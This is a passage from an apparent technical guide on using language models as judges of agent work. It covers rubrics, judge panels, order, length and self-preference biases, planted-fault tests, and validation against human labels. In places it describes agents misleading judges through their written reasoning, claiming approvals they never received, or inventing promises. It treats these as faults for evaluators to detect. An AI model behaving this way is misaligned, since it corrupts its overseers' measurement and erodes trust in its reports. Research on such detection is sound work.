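A judge may not know the right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When a model graded the exam, its grading differed substantially from the examiners'. This doesn't prove that missing knowledge caused the poor grading, but it is a good reason to give the judge outside help on specialist work.

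Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how much a reference answer helps. Eleven open models judged pairs of answers from five datasets with human preferences, and GPT-4o wrote most of the reference answers. Average accuracy depended on how the judge was told to use them:

| Guidance for the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference answer | 72.3% |
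| Judge writes its own reference answer first | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's reference answer, with little instruction on using it | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's reference answer, with detailed instructions | 79.1% |

Part of the last gain came from a better prompt, since Shi and colleagues' own prompt reached 73.7% without a reference answer. Weak judges benefited most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B, already at 85.2%, gained less than a point.

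The instructions that worked best here could cause problems in an agent evaluation because they tell the judge to favor the answer that better matches the reference and to discourage content that goes beyond it. For the Houston request, the reference should therefore give the Rockets' latest score but, like the program's checks, state only the conditions the hotel must meet.

### Rubrics

A rubric can go further by splitting the judge's work into separate questions. MKA has 14,284 criteria, an average of 71 per task. Each one states the value, tolerance or property the judge should look for, so the judge doesn't have to solve the task again.

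Experts rarely disagree about criteria like these. Singh and colleagues had three experts grade work from 50 tasks, and all three gave the same verdict on 99.7% of the criteria. GDPval's experts, who chose between whole products, agreed on only 71% of comparisons. MKA's judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the three experts 96.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

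The agreement study covered mainly the more important criteria, so agreement rates may differ for minor formatting points. More importantly, the experts agreed so often because an expert had already spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, solving it and writing the rubric. This method suits a financial model with known totals better than a briefing whose value depends on how persuasive it is. Experts can also agree that a report meets every criterion even when the rubric omits something the client needs.

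Small grading errors add up over 71 criteria. Taking the experts' majority as correct, the judge wrongly passed 7.1% of unmet criteria and wrongly failed 2.1% of met ones. If the errors are independent, flawless work would get full marks only about 22% of the time (0.979^71). Singh and colleagues therefore report the weighted share of criteria met, which is a steadier measure than the share of tasks with full marks. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 73.3% on this measure doesn't mean that it succeeded on 73.3% of tasks.

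Rubrics help less when the judge sees two answers together. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, rubrics made inferred preferences 2.5 points more accurate when the judge scored each answer separately, but only about 1 point more accurate when it saw both. The other answer probably gives the judge some of the standard that a rubric would provide.

### Panels and agreement between judges

Some evaluators use several judges and take a majority vote. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 90% of the time.

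Suppose instead that all the judges are wrong together on 20% of the pairs, and each is wrong independently on 13% of the rest. Each judge is still right about 70% of the time, but a majority vote of nine judges is right only about 80% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that figure, because they would also be wrong on the shared 20%.

Mohammadi found this pattern with three votes from one model. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases no vote flagged the run. Voting tripled the cost without a measurable gain. Yagubyan found that 11 votes matched the judge's 50-vote verdict about 95% of the time, but that verdict could be wrong.

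Using different models as judges should remove some errors specific to one model, but the judges still share many causes of error. If every judge reads only the note, none can see that the agent paid too early. A wrong reference answer may mislead them all, and models trained on similar text may favor the same kinds of answers.

Shared errors also undermine attempts to estimate accuracy from agreement, without any verified outcomes. Suppose judges i and j choose between two attempts, with no ties, and are right with probabilities p_i and p_j. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a satisfies

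2a − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1).

Three judges give three such equations, which are enough to solve for each judge's accuracy if all three do better than chance. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, the equations give an accuracy of 90% for each judge.

The judges in the example above also agree about 82% of the time but are right only 70% of the time. The formula counts their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Shi and colleagues' detailed reference prompt raised both accuracy and agreement between judges, with agreement rising from 76.6% to 81.4%. But a wrong reference answer could raise agreement while lowering accuracy.

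Disagreement between judges is safer evidence than agreement because it sets a minimum for their average error rate. If one attempt is better and two judges choose different winners, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement on 20% of such pairs means an average error rate of at least 10%. Agreement doesn't set a maximum. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes repeated votes and varied prompts as heuristic corrections that don't explicitly model the judge's uncertainty. To estimate the judges' error rate, the evaluator needs cases where the correct verdict is known.

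### A sample prompt

A typical pairwise prompt, like one reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), has the judge choose the better response based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It doesn't mention tool results, and depth is of little use for judging a two-line note.

The prompt below is for the Houston booking task. Both attempts have already passed the program's checks, and the judge has the request, both trajectories and both notes.

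| Line of the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
| Two agents attempted the request below. Use only the records provided. | The judge may remember old scores or prices. |
| A program has confirmed both bookings and both scores. Do not grade them again. | A judge should not overturn a direct check. |
| Any downtown room under $180 is equally acceptable. | This prevents the judge from preferring a hotel for reasons the user didn't give. |
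| For each attempt, quote the user's approval of the booking and identify the step where the agent paid. Write "none" if there was no approval. | The judge has to find evidence in the trajectory, where an early payment is visible. |
| "I guess that works" counts as approval. Silence does not. | A rule for the doubtful case makes it more likely that both agents get the same treatment. |
| List each claim in the note and the tool result that supports it. Mark any others "unsupported". | Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed most invented promises. Mohammadi did not test a separate check of the reply, so this remedy needs its own test. |
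| An agent's account of its own work is a claim, not evidence. | An agent can write that it asked for approval when it did not. |
| Fail an attempt that paid before approval or made an unsupported claim. Otherwise pass it. | Each attempt gets its own verdict, so a double failure stays visible. |
| If only one passes, it wins. If both pass, choose the note that the group could use more easily. | The comparison covers only a matter of degree. |
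| Give no credit for extra steps, tools or length. | ToolEval's exploration criterion can reward unnecessary calls. The instruction may not remove the bias. |
| Declare a tie unless you can name a difference that matters to the group. | This should reduce arbitrary winners, although it may also hide small real differences. |
| Give your findings, then one verdict: FIRST, SECOND, TIE, BOTH FAIL or CANNOT TELL. | The findings come before the verdict, so a person can check them. The last option covers missing records. |

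Asking for written findings makes a verdict easier to audit but not necessarily more accurate. In one of Landesberg's scoring tests, an instruction to think step by step lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%. When Yagubyan gave two judges a second prompt with the same meaning but different wording, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The evaluator should therefore settle the wording before validating the judge, and repeat the validation after any edit.

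## Testing the judge for bias

A judge is biased if it consistently prefers outputs with a feature unrelated to how well the agent met the request. Even with a carefully worded prompt, a judge may prefer an output because it came first, is longer or came from a model related to the judge. An evaluator can measure many biases without human labels by changing one irrelevant feature of an output and checking whether the verdict changes.

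### Errors that blur a ranking and errors that reverse it

Suppose an accurate judge would prefer agent A to the reference output in 60% of comparisons and agent B in 50%. A less accurate judge picks the wrong winner at random in a share e of the comparisons, whichever agent it is judging. An agent with a true win rate of v then scores

observed win rate = v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e = e + (1 − 2e)v.

If e is 20%, A scores 56% and B scores 50%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but A stays ahead on average as long as e is below 50%. Running about 2.8 times as many tasks (1/0.6²) makes up for the smaller gap.

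If the judge also belongs to B's model family and turns another 8% of B's comparisons from losses into wins, B scores 58% and overtakes A. Running more tasks would make this wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

A bias that affects every agent equally usually doesn't change their ranking. For example, if the judge favors the first output and the agent under test always comes first, every tested agent's win rate will be too high. Rankings are most at risk from biases towards features that differ between agents, such as output length, style and underlying model.

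### Order of presentation

To test for order bias (favoring an output because of its position), the evaluator has the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the outputs the second time. The evaluator then counts the pairs in which the judge picks the same position both times, and so names two different winners. For MT-Bench in 2023, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge picked the same output in both orders.

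Reversals are still common. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges choose between summaries of 200 science articles, with no ties allowed. The reversal rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertisements and changed 31.4% of their verdicts on average after a swap. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the reversal rates of three small judges ranged from 25% to 76%.

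Some reversals are random error. If a judge picks its preferred output with probability p each time, independently, it reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this limit to four open model families. Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8% of pairs, more than independent random error can explain. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first output with probability q each time would reverse with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma 2's rate fits a q of about 0.88.

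A reversal rate below 50% could come from either cause. To separate them, the evaluator can submit the same pairs again in the same order. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, one judge changed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap but only 10.5% when the order stayed the same.

Here is a made-up result for 200 pairs of notes:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
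|---|---|
| The agent wins both times | 110 |
| The reference wins both times | 40 |
| The first note wins both times | 40 |
| The second note wins both times | 10 |

The reversal rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The agent's win rate is 75% when its note always comes first and 60% when it always comes second. The 15-point difference arises because there are 40 "first" reversals and only 10 "second" reversals, and (40 − 10)/200 is 15%. Random error alone would produce roughly equal numbers of each, so this judge favors the first note.

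The direction of the bias can change with the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues found that judges tended to favor the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, favored the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. An evaluator who moves the user's request from the top of the prompt to the bottom should therefore repeat the swap test.

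Newer judges also differ greatly in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them it picked whichever summary was shown second in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on only 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the second position.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) concludes that order bias is now negligible, but it tested judges on pairs of identical answers and let them declare a tie. For each of the five judges, the share of verdicts for the first answer differed from the share for the second by at most 0.04. A judge can easily pass this test by declaring ties and still rely on order when two answers differ slightly, as competing agents' outputs usually do.

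The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. In the example above, this gives the agent a win rate of 67.5%, halfway between the two single-order figures. It doubles the number of judgments. It also discards information, because a judge that reverses its verdict on most pairs will give every agent a score near 50%.

Zarei and colleagues reduced the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% by allowing an "Equal" verdict and having the judge consider each criterion before deciding. Lower disagreement means the judge is more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that always answered "Equal" would have no disagreement.

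The order of the criteria in a rubric can also bias a judge, and swapping the outputs doesn't address this. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed order with rankings from a balanced set of orders. Even with the least biased judge, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases. Shuffling the criteria for each task at least prevents one order from affecting the whole evaluation.

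### Length and style

Length bias is a preference for longer outputs even when the extra text adds nothing. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although winners were only about 14 words longer on average. The researchers then held every summary to about 10% of its article's length. The longer summary still won 57%, with an average length difference of about one word.

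A longer summary can contain more useful facts, so the 74% may not all be bias. For a cleaner test, Soumik gave judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a copy of the other, padded with text of no value to about 2.8 times the length. Soumik also tested for style bias, a preference for how an answer looks or sounds, by presenting the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text.

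The scores below are the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted version minus the share for the other. Zero means no net preference:

| Judge | Padding | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the style pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. The judges tested are older models, so an evaluator should repeat the test on the current judge instead of relying on these results.

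The length test needs a control, because a judge that always chose the shorter answer would pass it but would also reward an agent for leaving things out. Soumik therefore included 25 pairs in which one answer was cut short, and all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. For the Houston task, the evaluator could make two altered copies of a correct note, one with repeated sentences added and one with the score removed. The judge shouldn't prefer either copy to the original.

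Comparing outputs side by side can make these biases worse. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers a judge had rejected and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but its preference changed in only 9% of cases when it scored the answers separately.

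In a second test, a program confirmed that both answers followed all the formatting instructions, and the judges were supposed to assess only that. They declared a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons, but gave the two answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they saw them separately.

This is another reason to keep yes-or-no requirements out of comparisons. It is weaker evidence for using separate scores in general, since separate scores can also hide real differences. Some of the 35% may reflect improvement, since another model rewrote the answers and may have made some of them clearer.

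Telling the judge to ignore length is easy but unreliable. Tripathi and colleagues included that instruction in their prompt for the formatting test, and the judges still favored wordier answers. Converting both outputs to the same plain format is more dependable for a short note, but it would be a mistake for a slide deck, where the layout is part of the work.

Evaluators can also control length before or after judging. Zarei and colleagues used a program that counted the words in each summary and sent it back for revision until it met the target length, because the models' first drafts did so only 7% to 60% of the time. Revising an agent's report this way changes the work being evaluated. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) instead leaves the outputs unchanged and estimates the win rate as if both outputs were the same length. If an agent's reports are longer because they contain more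 of what the user needs, this correction can unfairly lower the agent's win rate.

### The judge's own work and related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output by more than the quality justifies. It could explain the GPT-4 Turbo agent's success with a GPT-4 Turbo judge, and it may also extend to models from the same family. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) gave early evidence of the bias and found it stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own text.

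A judge may score its own work higher because the work is better, so a high score alone does not show bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own text 1.09 points above other models' text, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality by keeping only pairs of answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. They measured how often each of 20 judges picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer when neither was its own. The results ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored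 other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

A weakness of this method is that the baseline averages over many other models' answers. If most judges favor LongCat's style, LongCat will appear biased toward its own answers even if it favors them no more than other judges do.

Awuni and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Their Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, 7.6 points more than the 54.4% that judges from the other three families gave the same answers. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers gives a gap of 16 points, which also reflects the strength of Qwen's answers. Across the four families, the gap between judges on the same answers ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

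An evaluator can run a small version of this test with a second judge from an unrelated family. Suppose the main judge gives a related agent a 62% win rate and the second judge gives it 54%, while for unrelated agents the two judges average 51% and 50%. The main judge's win rate is 8 points higher for the related agent but only 1 point higher for unrelated agents, so the related agent's extra gain is 7 points. Both judges must see the same outputs, and the unrelated agents should have no connection to either judge.

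Even this can't show which judge is right, because the main judge may correctly favor work that the second one underrates. Verified outcomes are needed to settle the question. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had judges compare their own answers with other models' on tasks with checkable answers, and examined the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

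On mathematics problems, when the judge Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer from such a pair, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the judge still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the judge's own answers were seldom wrong, so a high overall accuracy can hide very poor judgment of its own mistakes. For example, suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses all 96 of those and 3 of its 4 wrong answers. Then 96 of the 99 answers of its own that it chose are correct.

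Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether such mistakes depend on who wrote the answer. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer, so they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of winning against a correct one, and other models' wrong answers about 34%. Only the 20-point difference suggests self-preference, and it comes from just 20 examples. Across all the experiments, this control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference.

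A judge related to one of the agents may still produce a wrong ranking, even if it has no preference for its own text. An agent built on the judge's own model will probably fail many of the same tasks the judge would fail, so the judge may miss that agent's failures more often than other agents'.

The evaluator should take pairs with exactly one verified success and calculate, for each agent, how often the judge prefers that agent's failed attempt to the successful one. If this happens 30% of the time for an agent related to the judge but only 10% of the time for unrelated agents, the judge gives the related agent an unfair advantage, whatever the cause.

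A model can also inherit a judge's preferences through training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models on each set. The three original models then judged these students. The leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the rates that student gets from the two judges in a pairing, as a percentage of that average. If a judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the first judge's rate is 20% above it.

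The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The data's author was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, different generation | 2.8% |

These figures come only from the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing. The GPT-4o and Llama pairing showed almost no leakage. Leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge's model. The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, which suggests that they were responding to inherited style rather than authorship.

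ToolEval was vulnerable to this problem because ChatGPT judged ToolLLaMA, which had learned from solution paths that ChatGPT produced. Leakage could help explain why ToolLLaMA with DFSDT dropped in the ranking when GPT-4o rescored it, but the set of tasks had also changed.

The best remedy is a judge unrelated to any of the agents, but developers rarely disclose all their training data, so it is hard to confirm that a judge is unrelated. A panel of judges from different model families helps only if no family dominates it. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, a panel with one judge from the same family as a competing agent gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

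Changes to the prompt help less. Having the judge compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in Yang and colleagues' study. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student model more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 points with the basic prompt and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but this requires extra data.

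### Longer trajectories and missed tool errors

Judges that read trajectories can have other biases. They may favor a longer trajectory because it looks more thorough, or a smooth account even when the agent used the wrong date or a tool that doesn't exist. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* that judges of plain text also failed to penalize false information that people had deliberately added to answers.

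KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, offers a pairwise counterpart to Mohammadi's test with planted faults. The evaluator starts with a correct trajectory, damages a copy in one known way, and checks in both orders whether the judge prefers the original. There are nine kinds of damage, shown here with examples from the Houston task:

| Damage | Example | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | Searches for a room next Friday | About the same |
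| Wrong tool | Looks for a hotel with the sports API | About the same |
| Invented tool | Calls a room-rating tool that doesn't exist | Longer |
| Missing argument | Searches for a hotel without giving a date | Slightly shorter |
| Meaningless argument | Adds a jersey number to the hotel search | Slightly longer |
| Missing step | Never looks up the game | Shorter |
| Altered tool result | Changes 112–104 to 112–140 | About the same |
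| Early stop | Ends halfway through | Shorter |
| Repeated steps | Runs the same hotel search three more times | Longer |

A judge that always picked the shorter trajectory would pass the tests for repeated steps and invented tools without noticing either fault, but it would fail the tests for missing steps and early stops. The evaluator should therefore include damage that lengthens the trajectory, damage that shortens it, and damage that leaves its length unchanged.

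KC reports results only for text answers, from one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In English, 81.5% of its choices favored the undamaged answer, but it gave the same verdict in both answer orders only 63% of the time. It preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of the English verdicts and 25% of the Hindi ones. With only ten original answers per language, these figures are rough. They also don't show how strongly a judge favors longer trajectories, so the evaluator has to measure that.

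Suppose the evaluator damages 100 correct trajectories in each of four ways and has the judge choose a winner in both orders. The results, which are invented, might be:

| Damage | Original wins both | Verdict reverses | Damaged copy wins both | Verdicts for the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 46 | 24 | 30 | 58% |
| Invented tool | 58 | 22 | 20 | 69% |
| Wrong argument | 41 | 50 | 9 | 66% |
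| Early stop | 97 | 3 | 0 | 98.5% |

The last column counts each reversal as half a win for the original. For repeated steps, that gives (46 + 12)/100, or 58%. In 30 pairs the judge chose the longer copy both times, which order bias can't explain. It seems to favor longer trajectories, which may also be why it often accepted the invented tool, since that damage adds a step.

The wrong-argument result has a different cause. The judge reversed on half of the pairs and rarely chose the damaged copy both times, so it probably missed the wrong date and fell back on the order of the trajectories. If it always chooses correctly when it notices the error and has an even chance of being right when it doesn't, it noticed the error in a share d of the pairs, where

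66% = d + (1 − d)/2.

This gives a d of 32%. With 100 trajectories, the 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 44%, so a small improvement after changing the prompt could be due to chance.

The judge shouldn't prefer the copy padded with repeated steps, though a tie is acceptable if the prompt tells it to ignore unnecessary work. For the other three faults, the original should win. If the judge can declare ties, the evaluator should count them separately, because a judge that calls everything a tie would otherwise appear free of bias.

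The damaged trajectory has to be realistic. If someone changes tonight's date in a call to next Friday's but leaves tonight's prices in the tool result, the judge might notice the mismatch instead of the wrong date. Mohammadi avoids this by running the edited calls again so the results match. The original trajectory also has to be correct, and the edit has to make it worse, since some edits, such as removing an unnecessary step, could improve it.

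The direct checks that run before the judge can catch many of these faults by comparing every tool name and required argument with the list of available tools. Mohammadi's rule checker caught all 50 calls with an invented product code and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but it missed all 50 cases in which the agent used a real tool at the wrong point. A stricter rule about the order of calls caught those cases, but it also flagged 27 of 47 ordinary agent runs that the original checker had passed. The judge is therefore better used to detect wrong choices among available tools than to detect calls to tools that don't exist.

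Comments in the record can also sway a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can mislead judges about whether it succeeded. Letting a judge check the work with tools helps only if the judge trusts what it finds. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but failed the run because an "expert" had left a false note that something was wrong. Without the note, the judge had scored the same work 0.99 out of 1. An evaluator should therefore keep other reviewers' opinions out of the prompt, and test any automatic check before telling the judge to rely on it.

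## Validating the judge against human-verified outcomes

Tests with planted faults can't show how often a judge is wrong about real agents' attempts. To measure that, people have to establish what happened in a sample of attempts, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's verdicts:

1. Sample attempts from every agent, on easy and hard tasks, including attempts that the judge passed and attempts that it failed.
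2. Have at least two people label each attempt from the full record, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels.
3. Measure how often the people agree, then settle their disagreements.
4. Count the judge's errors in each direction, separately for each agent.
5. Repeat the check when the judge, its prompt, the agents or the tasks change.

### Choosing the attempts

Labeling equal numbers of the judge's passes and failures can overstate the share of real failures it catches. Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 booking attempts and fails 100, and people label 100 attempts from each group. They find 80 real failures among the attempts the judge failed and 10 among those it passed. In this sample, the judge caught 80 of 90 failures, or 89%. But the 100 labeled passes were drawn from 900, so the full set has about 90 missed failures, and the judge caught only about 80 of 170, or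 47%. Sampling the rarer verdict more heavily saves labeling time, but the evaluator then has to weight each group's results by its size in the full set.

The judge should be tested on attempts that were not used to improve its prompt, since the prompt may end up fitted to the ones that were. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) set aside 51 of the 351 web tasks in *AgentRewardBench* for development and kept the other 300 for testing. Splitting by task is safer than splitting by attempt, because two agents often make the same mistake on the same task.

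A reasonable minimum for validating the judge is 100 human-verified successes and 100 human-verified failures. If the judge passes 90 of the 100 successes, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is still about 83% to 94%.

### Getting labels worth trusting

The people verifying outcomes need the request, every tool call and result, the final state and a written definition of success. Lù and colleagues used six researchers who study web agents. These researchers read the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots were not enough.

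In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of agents' work on 305 long computer tasks, and each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. At first, reviewers only commented on an annotator's labels, but they found it hard to give comprehensive feedback, so Wang and colleagues had each reviewer label the task independently before seeing the annotator's version. The independent labels also provided a fair measure of agreement between people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 to 0.99 depending on the question.

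People also miss defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators independently read 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator caught a real defect that the other missed. Majority voting is a poor way to settle such cases, because two people who overlooked a wrong date would outvote the one who noticed it.

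It helps to sort disagreements by cause:

- **Missed evidence.** One person noticed that the agent searched for next Friday and the other didn't. Pointing to the step settles it.
- **An unclear requirement.** The hotel is two blocks outside the official downtown district. The evaluator writes a rule and applies it to every attempt, including those already labeled.
- **A difference of judgment.** One person thinks a curt note to the group is good enough and the other doesn't. No further evidence will settle this, so the attempt should stay marked as disputed.

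The evaluator can then calculate the judge's error rates with and without the disputed attempts. If the rates differ a lot, the task needs a clearer definition of success before anyone can say how good the judge is. The evaluator should report the level of agreement between people before any discussion.

Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's attempts on one benchmark, and the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. If both err independently at the same rate e, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of attempts, so each annotator's error rate is about 6%. A perfect judge would then appear wrong about 6% of the time when compared with one person's labels.

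Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of phone-agent attempts, while the best judge matched the final labels on 90.9%. These figures don't show that the judge is better than a person, because the judge was compared with settled labels, while the annotators, who are fallible, were compared with each other. By the same calculation and under the same assumption, each annotator would match the truth about 94% of the time.

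With three or more annotators, it is fairer to leave out one person at a time and check whether the judge or that person agrees more with the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test* (2025) makes this a statistical test. It suits questions of taste, such as which note is clearer, but can be too lenient on questions of fact, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will do well.

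### Reading the table of counts

Suppose people and a judge have each labeled 200 attempts at requests like the Houston booking:

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 108 | 32 | 140 |
| Judge: fail | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

These counts give five measures:

| Measure | What it means | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of attempts with the same verdict | 156/200 = 78% |
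| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.52 |
| Precision | Share of the judge's passes that are real successes | 108/140 = 77% |
| Recall | Share of real successes that the judge passes | 108/120 = 90% |
| False-pass rate | Share of real failures that the judge passes | 32/80 = 40% |

For kappa, the judge passes 70% of the attempts and people pass 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 42% and both would fail 12%, so they would agree 54% of the time by chance. Then

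kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52.

Recall divided by precision is the ratio of reported successes to real ones. Here it is 1.17, so the judge reports a 70% success rate when the true rate is 60%.

Precision depends heavily on how good the agent is. With the same recall and false-pass rate, this judge's precision would be 95% for an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and 36% for one that succeeds on 20%. A precision figure from one set of agents therefore says little about the next set. Recall and the false-pass rate carry over better, though they can also differ between agents. Suppose the 200 attempts came from two agents:

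| Agent | Real successes | Successes the judge passed | Failures the judge passed | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69% |
| B | 50 of 100 | 45 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 71% |

The judge passes 90% of both agents' successes, but it passes far more of B's failures, perhaps because B describes its work more confidently. It therefore ranks B first, although A's success rate is 20 points higher. The combined table does not show this.

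### High agreement with almost no information

Raw agreement can be high when one verdict is much more common than the other. Elkoussy and Perez had three models find functions and classes in 16 code repositories. A fixed rule checked whether every file and name in an answer appeared in something the agent had read. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checked whether the tool results supported the answer. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 attempts, but kappa was only 0.09.

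The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, which is enough to reconstruct the counts:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: supported | 47 | 354 |
| Rule: not supported | 76 | 1,440 |

Nearly all the agreement between the rule and the judge comes from answers that both rejected. A rule that rejected everything would have agreed with the judge 93.6% of the time. When the actual rule accepted an answer, the judge accepted it only 12% of the time.

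The rule rejected 76 of the 123 answers that the judge accepted. This doesn't fit Elkoussy and Perez's interpretation of the judge's lower rate, which is that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. One possible reason for the rejections is that the rule ignores directory listings, where an agent can see a file's name without opening the file. But the rule accepts an agent that says it doesn't know, because that answer names nothing to check. No people labeled these attempts, so the figures can't show which method was right more often.

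A low kappa doesn't always mean the labels are poor. The two annotators of the food-ordering agent agreed on 90% of conversations, but their kappa was only 0.61 because defects were rare and they would have agreed on 74% by chance. With only 80 conversations, the confidence interval for that kappa runs from 0.33 to 0.83. Publishing the four counts avoids most of these problems, since readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

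### Web and phone agents

AgentRewardBench is the main early test of judges on agents' full trajectories. It has 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks. None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts each judge passed were failures. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The benchmarks' own rules missed more successes, with 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Dividing recall by precision shows that the GPT-4o judge reported about 19% more successes than people found, while the rules reported about a third fewer.

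The size of the error depended on the agent. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the success rates were:

| Agent | People | GPT-4o judge | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
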